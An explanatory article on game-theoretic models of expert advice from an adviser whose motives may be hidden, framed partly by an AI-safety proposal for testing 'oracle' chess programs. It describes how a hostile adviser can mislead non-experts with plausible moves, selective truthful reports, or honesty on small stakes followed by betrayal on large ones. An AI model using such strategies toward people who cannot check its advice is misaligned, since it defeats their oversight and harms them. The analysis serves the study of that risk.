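# Expert advisers with hidden motives: how a non-expert who cannot check the advice can be misled

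## Advisers who know more than the person they advise

People often have to act on advice from someone who knows far more about a subject than they do. This becomes dangerous when the expert privately wants a different result from the person he advises, and that person cannot check the advice. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) have worked on this problem.

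Suppose a weak chess player badly wants to win a game, and a master advises him to give up a bishop for a pawn. The sacrifice may begin a winning combination that the master can see and the player cannot, or it may simply lose the bishop. The player has heard that some of the masters in the room have bet on his opponent, and he does not know whether this master is one of them. He can ask for reasons, but a dishonest master can give reasons too, and the player does not understand chess well enough to tell honest reasons from dishonest ones.

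Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed creating this situation with chess programs as the advisers. The player would get one randomly chosen program for the whole game, either a friendly one whose advice is always meant to help him win or a hostile one whose advice is always meant to make him lose. He would know the odds but not which program he had, and both programs would be far stronger than he or his opponent. The odds of a hostile program would be high enough that a player who always obeyed would do worse than one who never listened. The open question is whether he can do better than both by taking only some of the advice.

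The hostile program cannot simply recommend blunders, because the player would notice and stop listening. It needs moves that look sound and fail a few turns later. The friendly program has troubles of its own, since the best move on the board can look plain weird to a human, and a hostile program can say anything that a friendly one can. (Volunteers have since played a version with human advisers, one honest and two lying, which *Deception Chess* records.)

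### What the deception needs

The master is the *adviser*, the better-informed party who recommends an action but does not take it. The player is the *advisee*, who decides and bears the result. The *knowledge gap* is the difference between them in skill or information on the question at hand. The adviser has a *hidden motive* if he has an aim that conflicts with the advisee's and that the advisee cannot observe. *Checking* the advice means finding out whether it is good before relying on it, without taking the adviser's word.

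The deception works only if the adviser knows more than the player, their interests conflict, and the player can't check the advice. If the player were a master, he would see the flaw in the sacrifice as quickly as the adviser did and lose only the moment it took to reject it. Even a smaller gap in skill would help him, because the adviser can mislead him only with moves whose flaws he can't see, and there are fewer such moves when he can see further ahead.

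Game theorists have worked out exactly why the conflict of interest matters. They use the term *cheap talk* for advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that nobody can prove true or false when it is given. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that if adviser and advisee rank the possible outcomes alike, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which the adviser reveals everything he knows. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff as if the advice had contained no information. An adviser whom the advisee recognises as an enemy can therefore do little harm with words alone, because the advisee can ignore him and be no worse off than without an adviser. The master with a bet on the opponent is dangerous because, as far as the player knows, he might be a friend.

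Being able to check advice can protect an advisee who could not have found the answer himself. Someone who could never work out the combination of a safe can still try the one an adviser gives him. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the advisee chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as his payoff. If he can easily compute the output for any inputs, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of his time. The task is harder if he can only estimate the output. Friendly and hostile advisers will then both offer inputs that look good on a rough estimate, but the true payoff will probably be much better than it looks if the adviser is friendly and much worse if he is hostile. A good result on a rough check is therefore weaker evidence for an adviser's suggestion than for one drawn at random, because a hostile adviser would have chosen the suggestion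 knowing that it had to pass.

### Incompetence, open bias and hidden action

Much bad advice comes from well-meaning advisers who do not know their subject. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models a well-meaning expert whose competence is in doubt. He wants the advisee to take an action if and only if it is good, which it is half the time. A competent expert can name a condition that helps to predict whether the action is good, while an incompetent one names a condition that predicts nothing, so an advisee who follows him is right half the time. If the expert were instead fully informed and had the opposite aim, an advisee who trusted him would be wrong every time. Unlike the incompetent expert, who errs at random, the hostile expert chooses when to mislead, and he can choose better the more he knows.

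Honest error also has a simpler remedy. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers software that is honest but fallible. A user who cannot tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice does best to accept all of it, provided that the software is right more often than he is. Suppose it is right in 80% of cases and he is right in 60%. If he overrules it in a random half of the cases, he will be right in about 70%, compared with 80% if he had always accepted its advice. This reasoning fails when the adviser has a hidden motive, because it assumes that past accuracy is a guide to the next answer. A hostile adviser can be right about every small matter and wrong about the most important one.

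People have some defences against misinformation, whether accidental or intentional. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans need mental mechanisms to guard against it because they depend so heavily on communication. It is unclear how much these mechanisms can help when the speaker understands the subject and the listener does not.

An *open bias* is a conflict of interest whose direction and size the advisee knows. A buyer on a used-car lot, for example, knows that the salesman wants to sell a car, and discounts what he says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model, in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver who then acts. The sender makes his report vague, so the receiver learns only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their aims are, the better the receiver can expect to do. The receiver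 loses detail, but the sender does not systematically fool him, because he interprets each report in light of what the sender wants, whereas an advisee who faces a hidden motive does not know what to correct for.

The economics of *principal and agent* comes closer still, and is easy to confuse with the problem of advice. Ross (1973) defined an agent as someone who acts for or on behalf of someone else, the principal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided the difficulties of such relationships into two types. Under *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does. Shareholders cannot watch their managers' decisions in detail, and a patient cannot check whether his physician is as diligent as he could be. Under *hidden information*, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see what the agent does and still not know whether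 it was the right thing to do.

Advice is a nearly pure case of hidden information. A chess player advised by a master sees the whole action, because he makes the move himself, but he lacks the master's knowledge of where the move leads. This limits how much closer supervision could help him. A camera in the operating theatre might expose a lazy surgeon, but a beginner cannot learn whether a sacrifice is sound just by watching the board.

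The other difference is that the adviser's motive is hidden. In the typical hidden-action model, the principal knows that the agent dislikes effort and likes money, and sets the payment accordingly, usually by making the fee depend on the result. A master with a large enough bet on the other side will not care about the fee. The nearest parallel in Arrow's survey is the insurance company that cannot tell its high-risk customers from its low-risk ones. Insurers address this by offering cheaper cover to people who accept a larger deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays himself). Customers then sort themselves by what they choose, because the two kinds want different contracts. This kind of sorting fails with a hostile adviser, because he wants whatever an honest adviser would choose, at least until he is ready to use the trust that it earns him.

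### When blind trust pays

An advisee who can judge neither the advice nor the adviser may still do well to obey. The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. In the rule that Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, set out, three quantities settle the matter: P, the chance that the other party is trustworthy; G, the gain if he is; and L, the loss if he is not. For advice, the rule is to follow it when

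P × G > (1 − P) × L,

or, in Coleman's form, when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G. Solving for P gives a break-even chance of honesty of L/(G + L). The rule assumes that the advisee neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake.

G and L must be measured against what the advisee would get by acting alone. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position has almost nothing to lose, and Miller and colleagues note that he would probably take the advice even if he thought the adviser was more likely hostile than not.

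In a simpler example, a prize lies behind one of N doors. The adviser knows which one, and the advisee may open only one door. If the advisee guesses, he wins with probability 1/N. If he follows the advice, he wins when the adviser is honest and loses when the adviser is hostile, so his chance of winning is P, the probability that the adviser is honest. Following the advice is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/N.

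With a £1,000 prize behind one of ten doors, a guess is worth £100 on average. Honest advice improves on that by £900, and hostile advice loses the £100. If the adviser has a 20% chance of being honest, the expected gain from following the advice is 0.2 × £900, or £180, and the expected loss is 0.8 × £100, or £80. The advisee should therefore follow the advice, even though the adviser is four times as likely to be hostile as honest. With a hundred doors, following the advice is worthwhile if the chance of honesty is above 1%.

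Below the threshold, a hostile adviser can make the advice useless by sometimes telling the truth. If he always lied, the advisee could improve the odds by avoiding the recommended door. Suppose there are ten doors and a 5% chance that the adviser is honest. If a hostile adviser points to the prize one time in nineteen, the recommended door holds the prize one time in ten, like any other, so the advice carries no information.

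Blind trust carries little risk in the door game because the worst outcome is an empty room, which is also what a guess usually produces. The risk is much greater if one of the nine empty doors instead hides a fine of £10,000, even if the advisee may walk away. Guessing would lose him £900 on average, so on his own he would walk away with nothing. An honest adviser gains him £1,000, while a hostile one, who knows where the fine is, costs him £10,000. To make blind trust worthwhile, the chance that the adviser is honest must now exceed about 91%, up from 10%. Miller and colleagues find a similar contrast in the board game Go if the advisee plays for the highest score and not simply to win. His score can always fall a good deal further, so he would almost never follow advice blindly. They also describe a game with two doors to open and a trap behind one of them, in which a hostile adviser has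 reason to begin with good advice.

Real decisions often risk a large loss for a small gain. Coleman's example is a loan rather than advice, but the same arithmetic applies. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. The manager arranged it in minutes, with nothing signed. The bank could lose the whole sum, while it stood to gain only some interest and the shipowner's future business. If those gains were worth £10,000 (an illustrative figure), the manager needed to be more than 95% sure that the shipowner would repay the loan.

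The banker may well have known, since merchant banks depend on such knowledge. Coleman observes that P, the probability that the trusted person is trustworthy, is often less well known than the possible gain or loss, and that people look for information to move their estimate of P clear of the break-even point. An advisee whose adviser may have a hidden motive has to do the same, but much of what he learns about the adviser comes from the adviser.

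### Why the question arises for AI

Miller and colleagues chose chess because programs already outplay every human at it. They hoped that practice there would help people deal with a future AI system that was far more capable than its users and could affect the world only through the messages it sent. People already act on answers from more ordinary systems, often without checking them. In 2024, 17% of US adults told KFF, a health policy research organisation, that they used chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month. By June 2026, the figure for AI tools and chatbots together was 29%, according to Good Morning America's *Americans increasingly using AI bots* (2026). An earlier KFF poll, cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, found that about 42% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health never followed up with a doctor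 or other professional.

These surveys are evidence about whether people check a chatbot's advice, not about its motives. Unchecked advice can be honest, but users usually cannot tell whether it is. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio who appears in WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards his debts or into a retirement account. It suggested the retirement account, and he followed the advice. He sees a human adviser once a year, but it may be decades before he knows whether the choice was right.

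## When the adviser's bias is known

The regional manager of a manufacturing firm knows how much new capacity her plant can use. The head of the firm does not, but he has to decide how much to build. The manager likes running a large division, so she wants somewhat more capacity than he does, and he knows this. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses a firm much like this one to study Crawford and Sobel's model of open bias.

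### Why only rough statements survive

The right amount of capacity for the firm lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager knows the true value, while the head of the firm thinks every value equally likely. The head wants to build the true amount, but the manager wants him to build that amount plus b, her bias. Each loses the square of the gap between what he builds and what they wanted, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Her advice is cheap talk, and both of them know b.

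Suppose the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05, meaning she wants the non-expert to settle on a figure 0.05 above the truth. If he believed any figure she named, she would name the truth plus 0.05. He would expect this and subtract 0.05, but then she would do better to add 0.10. Whatever amount he subtracts, she gains by adding 0.05 more than that, so he cannot rely on exact figures.

Rough statements can remain credible because the adviser cannot exaggerate them by just a little. Suppose she can say "low", "medium" or "high", and he responds by building about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the true value is 0.05, she would like him to build 0.10. Saying "low" gets her 0.07, which is close, while "medium" gets her 0.30, which is too much even for her, so she tells the truth.

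Her incentives also fix where one word gives way to the next. Take a cut-off at t, with a range of length x below it and a range of length y above it. The head of the firm builds the midpoint of whichever range she reports, which is t − x/2 for the lower and t + y/2 for the upper. If the truth is exactly t, she wants t + b, and she must be indifferent between the two reports. That happens only when t + b lies halfway between the two midpoints:

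t + b = t + (y − x)/4, and so y = x + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The lowest range needs to have some length, so N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The largest N that passes this test is the greatest number of messages that the advisee can usefully distinguish.

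With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and the other two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, which puts the cut-offs at 2/15 and 7/15. "Low" narrows the truth down to about an eighth of the scale, while "high" leaves more than half of it open, so an adviser who is biased upwards is most informative when she says "low".

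The rule allows two messages only if b is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, she can convey nothing. If he took "low" to mean a value of 0, even a manager whose plant needed no capacity would be at least as happy to have him build 0.5, which is what he would build without advice, so she would never have a reason to say "low". The table shows how quickly the advice deteriorates as b rises toward 1/4. The typical error is the square root of the advisee's average squared miss, calculated from the formula Jain and Roy give.

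| Adviser's bias (b) | Messages the advisee can distinguish | Advisee's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

The manager gains nothing on average from being known to exaggerate, because the head of the firm allows for her bias and builds the right amount on average. She still gets less capacity than she wants, and his errors hurt her too. Both would do better if he could bind himself to build whatever she asked for. With b = 0.05, he would always overbuild by 0.05, for a loss of 0.0025, compared with an average loss of about 0.016 when he interprets her three words. In this model, obeying an adviser with a known bias is better than any cheap talk as long as the bias is below about 0.29. But the promise is hard to keep, because once she has named her figure, he will want to build 0.05 less.

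The rule for N gives the most that the adviser can convey, and she may convey less. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser's words are unrelated to the truth and the advisee ignores them, even if the two want exactly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, which is a reason to hope that they will settle on it. The division into ranges does not depend on the even spread of values or the squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof of the general theorem, and the theorem still holds.

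*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory studies in which people revealed less as the conflict of interest grew, but often more than the theory allows. The paper also reports an experiment in which eight language models played the adviser, each knowing the true value, its bias and the payoffs. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium permits. The models generally announced the truth plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many ranges the theory predicts, the models built for step-by-step reasoning could often state a correct equilibrium, so lack of ability does not explain why they revealed so much. An advisee who knows the bias can subtract it from such a message and recover the truth exactly, but if he does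 not know it, he will be wrong by the full amount of the bias every time.

The manager can say something credible only because she does not want the largest plant possible. If the plant needs little, she wants only a little more than that. A job applicant wants the highest wage whatever his ability, and Sobel notes that cheap talk is then useless, since every applicant would say whatever raised the offer. A car salesman on commission has the same problem, but he may still be believable about which of two cars is better if he earns the same on both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, whose work Sobel describes, set out conditions under which an adviser can credibly rank things without being able to say how good any of them is. To convince a buyer that a particular car is good, the salesman has to produce something that the seller of a bad car could not.

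### Facts that the adviser can prove

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study what happens when the better-informed party can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as a certain standard by playing to it, but cannot prove that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose.

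Suppose every seller of a used car has an inspection report grading it from 1 to 10. All grades are equally common, and a car is worth £1,000 for each point. The seller can show the report or withhold it, but he cannot alter it, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If nobody showed a report, every car would sell for £5,500, and anyone with a grade of 6 or more would get more by showing his. A car without a report would then have a grade of 5 or below and be worth £3,000 on average, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 would show theirs too. That leaves grades 1 to 3, worth £2,000 on average, so the seller with a 3 would show his report, and then so would the seller with a 2. Buyers can therefore correctly assume that any car without a report has the lowest grade.

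Economists call this *unravelling*. It works no matter how badly the seller wants the sale, which makes it far more powerful than cheap talk. The buyer needs to know nothing about cars except how to read a grade, but he must assume the worst when a seller could show him a report and doesn't.

That assumption is too harsh if some sellers have no inspection report. Suppose half of all sellers never had an inspection and cannot prove it. Their cars are worth £5,500 on average, and sellers of cars graded 1 to 4 can withhold their reports and pass as uninspected. A car sold without showing a report then fetches about £4,640, the average value of all cars sold this way. The owner of a grade 1 car receives about £3,640 more than it is worth, while sellers who really have no report receive about £860 less than their cars are worth on average. Buyers pay a fair price overall, but they can no longer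 tell a bad car from an uninspected one.

Unravelling also fails if the advisee cannot read the evidence. If a buyer cannot tell a grade of 9 from a grade of 2, the seller of a bad car can show his report and call it excellent, so the buyer learns no more from the report than from cheap talk. The weak chess player is in the same position. He can see all the facts about the sacrifice on the board, but he cannot judge the master's analysis of them, so he cannot take the master's willingness to explain himself as a good sign or his silence as a bad one.

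### Misleading with a truthful report

An adviser who chooses what to investigate can also steer a decision without hiding any results. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least one half. At first, all either knows about the case is that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor then chooses an investigation and must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

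With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since a 30% chance of guilt is too low to convict. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. He picks one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of every seven innocent defendants.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, and clears the remaining 40. When the prosecutor reports a result that points to guilt, the judge works out that the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and the prosecutor never lies to her. (If she acquitted in a tie, he could make the investigation slightly more accurate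 and still get nearly 60%.)

The trick works because the judge will convict when the chance of guilt is only one half. A perfect investigation would make her certain of guilt in 30 cases, which is more certainty than the prosecutor needs. By mixing 30 innocent defendants in with the 30 guilty ones, he lowers the chance of guilt to one half and gets 60 convictions. He can't get more, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 defendants are.

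The judge understands the odds correctly, but the investigation leaves her no better or worse off. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. She would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to lobbyists and salespeople, who can also choose which study to commission or which test to run.

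### What the advisee has to know about the adviser

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the advisee has to know the direction and size of the bias. Suppose the head of the firm believes that b is 0.05, but the manager actually wants 0.6 more than he does. She will say "high" whatever the truth is, and he will build 0.73 every time. His average loss will be about 0.14, compared with about 0.08 if he ignored her and built 0.5. If he knew her true bias, listening to her would not increase his expected loss.

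An adviser's bias can change with circumstances, so even an advisee who knows the adviser well may find its size hard to track. In Jain and Roy's version, strong demand makes the manager want to expand by more than the firm does, so her account of local conditions becomes less credible. In their main example, a study that fully revealed demand would let her make five distinctions about local conditions after weak-demand news and none after strong-demand news. The firm does better with a deliberately imprecise study, which allows four distinctions after one report and two after the other. This remedy works only because both sides know how much conflict to expect after each report.

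A buyer who reads silence as bad news needs to know the direction of the seller's bias, but not its strength. Sobel notes that full disclosure depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as better news. If the head of the firm did not know whether the manager wanted a larger or smaller plant, he could not tell whether a survey she had withheld was a reason to build less or more.

The judge can work out the chance of guilt from the investigation's design and result without knowing the prosecutor's motive. But she must know how the investigation works and whether the report is honest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when honesty is in doubt. In its example, a central bank's official report is sometimes genuine and sometimes a message chosen by the political leader, and the firm reading it cannot tell which. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which the sender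 commits to a way of reporting and, after learning the truth, may secretly revise it. The original commitment holds with a set probability. The sender is in the prosecutor's position if it always holds, and the sender's words are cheap talk if it never does.

Suppose the prosecutor can replace the investigation's result with a finding of guilt in one case out of ten. If the judge knows this, she works out that a report of guilt is right only about 47% of the time and acquits everyone, unless the prosecutor chooses a more accurate investigation to regain her trust. If she does not know it, she convicts 64 defendants out of 100, 34 of them innocent. She reaches the right verdict in 66 cases, four fewer than if she had heard no evidence.

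## When the adviser's motive is hidden

The judge in the last example did not suspect that the prosecutor could alter the report. An advisee who does suspect his adviser still has to work out whether the adviser is honest or hostile, and he has little evidence except the adviser's conduct. That conduct helps him only if an honest adviser can do something that a hostile one would not copy.

Game theorists call an equilibrium *separating* if honest and hostile advisers behave differently, which lets the advisee tell them apart. They call it *pooling* if both kinds behave alike and the advisee can't tell which he has. An honest adviser wants separation. A hostile one wants pooling or, better still, what Miller and colleagues call a false separating equilibrium, in which the advisee wrongly believes he has identified a friend.

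An adviser's claim to be honest doesn't help a non-expert tell honest advisers from dishonest ones, because anyone can make it. Miller and colleagues use the legend of Scaevola to illustrate a signal that might work. Scaevola was a Roman captured while trying to kill a king who was besieging the city. He warned the king that Rome would keep sending assassins, which was hard to believe, since any assassin could expect to die under torture. Scaevola then held his right hand in a fire and showed no sign of pain. The king concluded that Romans really were determined enough to face torture, and offered peace.

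### The two-door game

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which the advisee must open two of many doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The adviser knows what is behind every door and recommends one before each choice. Suppose the great prize is worth 10 and the small one 3.

An honest adviser recommends the door with the great prize first. A hostile adviser could do the same to win the advisee's trust, but he would lose 10 and could use the trust only to send the advisee to an empty second door. With so many doors, an advisee who guessed would almost certainly pick an empty one anyway. A hostile adviser therefore doesn't reveal the great prize. An advisee who finds it behind the first door knows that his adviser is honest and can follow the second recommendation too. If he finds anything else, he should ignore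 the second recommendation.

One of the empty doors now has a trap behind it. The advisee loses 100 if he opens that door second and nothing if he opens it first. A hostile adviser now benefits from being trusted, because he would willingly give the advisee 10 for the chance to make him lose 100. If finding the great prize made the advisee trust the next recommendation, every hostile adviser would lead him to the great prize and then to the trap.

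Suppose hostile advisers always copy honest ones at the first door. Winning the great prize then gives the advisee no evidence about whether his adviser is honest. Following the second recommendation gains him 3 if the adviser is honest and loses him 100 if not, while a guess is worth roughly zero. By Coleman's rule, he should follow it only if the chance of honesty is above 100/103, or about 97%. An advisee who was 90% sure his adviser was honest should therefore ignore the second recommendation, even though the first won him the great prize.

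Below 97%, a hostile adviser won't copy every time, because that would mean giving the great prize to someone who was about to stop listening. He will copy only occasionally, and a simpler example below shows why.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the game with the trap has no separating equilibrium, but there seems to be one if nobody can open the same door twice. An honest adviser can recommend the trap door first, while it is harmless, and the great prize second. A hostile adviser would not copy him, because doing so would waste his only means of doing serious harm. The advisee goes without the small prize but no longer needs to be 97% sure that the adviser is honest.

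### Telling the truth until the stakes rise

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an advisee who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Promises don't help, so the adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser can build credibility in the same way, by telling the truth while little is at stake, and then lie when the stakes are high. Sobel described the situations in which the adviser benefits from this deception.

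A two-round example shows the reasoning (the numbers are not Sobel's). In each round the advisee chooses between two answers, each equally likely to be right. He wins the stake if he chooses correctly and loses it if he doesn't, so a guess is worth zero on average. The stake is 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. The adviser knows the right answers. An honest adviser gives them, and a hostile one gains whatever the advisee loses. Before the second round begins, the advisee finds out which answer was right in the first.

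In the second and last round, a hostile adviser has no reputation to protect, so he will lie if he expects the advisee to listen. The advisee should therefore follow the advice in that round if the adviser is more likely to be honest than hostile, and otherwise has no reason to follow it.

Suppose first that the adviser has a 60% chance of being honest. If a hostile adviser lies in the first round, he gains 1 but exposes himself, so the advisee guesses in the second round and the adviser's total gain is 1. If he tells the truth in the first round, he loses 1, but he gains 5 by lying in the second if the advisee still trusts him, for a total of 4. The advisee does still trust him, because both kinds of adviser tell the truth in the first round, which leaves the chance of honesty at 60%. A hostile adviser therefore always tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second, and the advisee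 then loses 5.

The advisee has made no mistake by following the advice, even when the adviser betrays him. He gains 6 with an honest adviser and loses 4 with a hostile one, for an average gain of 2, whereas he would average zero if he ignored all advice. He expects some betrayals and accepts them because he cannot otherwise benefit from honest advice.

With a 45% chance of honesty, this arrangement no longer works. If every hostile adviser told the truth in the first round, the advisee would still put the chance of honesty at 45% and would not follow the second piece of advice. A hostile adviser would have given up 1 for nothing, so he would do better to lie in the first round. But if every hostile adviser did that, a correct first answer would prove that the adviser was honest. The advisee would then follow the second piece of advice, and a hostile adviser could gain 4 by telling the truth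 first. Neither pattern is stable, so hostile advisers must sometimes tell the truth in the first round and sometimes lie.

How often hostile advisers tell the truth or lie in their first answer depends on the advisee. A correct first answer must leave him thinking the adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile. Out of 100 advisers, 45 are honest and 55 are hostile. All 45 honest advisers answer correctly, so 45 of the hostile ones must too, while the other ten lie and expose themselves. A hostile adviser therefore tells the truth with probability 45/55, or 9/11.

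The advisee, being undecided, does equally well in the second round whether he follows the advice or guesses. He must divide his choices so that the hostile adviser is undecided too. Let q be the probability that he follows the second piece of advice after a correct first answer. A hostile adviser who tells the truth first expects 5q − 1, and one who lies first gets 1. The two are equal when

5q − 1 = 1, and so q = 2/5.

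If the advisee followed more often than this, all hostile advisers would tell the truth first, and a correct answer would leave him only 45% sure that the adviser was honest, which is too low to justify following the advice. If he followed less often, they would all lie first, so a correct answer would prove that the adviser was honest, and he should then always follow the advice.

At 45%, the first-round advice is right nine times out of ten, and the advisee gains 0.8 on average. In the second round his average gain is zero. He avoids the worst losses by being suspicious, but he now ignores an honest adviser three times out of five on the more important question.

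The hostile adviser in this example loses little by telling the truth at first, because the first stake is small. If the advisee trusts him, he does better by telling the truth first only if the second stake is more than twice the first. With equal stakes he would lie at once, so a correct first answer would be strong evidence of honesty. A long record of good advice on small questions is therefore weak evidence of what the same adviser will do on a large one.

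In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) consider an advisee who is unsure of both an expert's ability and integrity. An expert who cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased may report truthfully, whatever his bias. The advisee then makes better decisions in the short term but learns only about the expert's ability. In an equilibrium with some misreporting, the advisee also learns about the expert's bias, which helps him decide whom to listen to later.

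Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people will give up a gain now so that others will believe them later. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which a leader with private information about the returns on a joint venture could recommend that the others invest. Investment often benefited the leader more than the followers. Leaders protected their credibility by holding back some recommendations that might have been profitable. But their interests only partly conflicted with their followers', so the experiment doesn't show how often people build trust in order to betray it.

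### How suspicion damages honest advice

In Sobel's model, honest advisers always tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked what happens if honest advisers can choose what to say and also want people to listen to them in future. In one application, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset that is equally likely to do well or badly. An honest adviser wants what the investor wants. A biased adviser has surplus stock of the asset to sell and always wants the investor to buy more. The investor sees how the asset performs and then consults the same adviser about another one.

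Suppose the adviser's private information is right 75% of the time, and the investor thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. If honest advisers report what they believe and biased ones always say "buy", the investor should revise his opinion of her as follows.

| Her advice | How the asset did | Chance that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Well | 43% |
| Buy | Badly | 20% |
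| Don't buy | Well or badly | 100% |

An adviser who says "buy" loses trust even when she is right, because a biased adviser would have said the same. If she says "don't buy", she gains trust even when she is wrong. An honest adviser who believes that the asset will do well must therefore choose between helping the investor now and keeping his trust for the next decision. She may lie and say "don't buy", even though she wants his trust only so that she can give him useful advice later.

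An honest adviser's lie achieves little if the investor expects it. The more often honest advisers say "don't buy" regardless of what they believe, the less the investor learns from it. That makes the lie less harmful to the current decision, and so more tempting. Meanwhile, biased advisers have less reason to say "buy", because it damages their reputation more and no one believes it. Morris shows that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, both kinds of adviser end up saying the same things, and the investor learns nothing from the first round of advice, including which advisers are honest.

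The title of Morris's paper comes from its opening example, a social scientist who is not racist but thinks that affirmative action is a poor way to combat racism. If she fears that saying so will make a policy maker think she is racist and discount her other advice, she may recommend affirmative action anyway. The policy maker would then have no reason to believe her recommendation even if it were sincere.

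Watching an adviser's record can still be worthwhile, because it may discourage biased advisers from pushing their favourite option every time and it helps the advisee learn whether his adviser is biased. Morris weighs these benefits against the honest adviser's incentive to lie and finds that either can be larger. All information is certain to be lost only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. If the first decision matters more to the investor than the second, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth in both rounds and the investor benefits from keeping track of what advisers say.

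*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which an honest car mechanic's concern for his reputation destroys all the value of his services. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the argument with a mechanic who has replaced 99 engines in a row, though a shorter run is enough to show how it works.

Suppose every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal chances, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one costs him 2, and he gets zero if he stays away. An honest mechanic shares the customer's interests, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once and can see what the mechanic did to earlier cars, but not what those cars needed.

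If 1% of mechanics are crooked, the odds that a given mechanic is crooked start at 1 to 99. Honest mechanics replace half the engines and crooked ones replace them all, so each replacement in an unbroken run doubles those odds. Because half the cars do need a new engine, a customer of a crooked mechanic loses 0.5 on average. Customers will therefore stay away once the odds exceed 2 to 1. After seven replacements in a row, the odds are 128 to 99, which customers would still accept if they expected an honest mechanic to do the right repair. An eighth replacement would raise the odds to 256 to 99 and put the mechanic out of business.

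If the eighth car needs a new engine, the honest mechanic can save his business by giving it a tune-up, which a crooked one would never do. He loses 2 on this job instead of gaining 1, but he proves he is honest and keeps all his future customers. If those customers are worth enough to him, he will do the tune-up.

The eighth customer can also work out that an honest mechanic in this position will give him a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is worth −0.5 to the customer on average, the same as a new engine from a crooked mechanic, so he stays away even if he is almost certain that the mechanic is honest. Seven replacements in a row would therefore ruin the mechanic just as eight would, so an honest mechanic will refuse to make the seventh. The seventh customer sees this and stays away, and the same argument applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Nobody hires the mechanic,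 although 99% of mechanics are honest and would do the right repair if they had no reputation to worry about.

Wolitzky's simpler proof assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is honest. With these payoffs, the proof applies if he values all his future jobs together more than three present ones. Without the assumption about hiring, he may get some work, but his average gain still shrinks towards zero as he puts more weight on the future.

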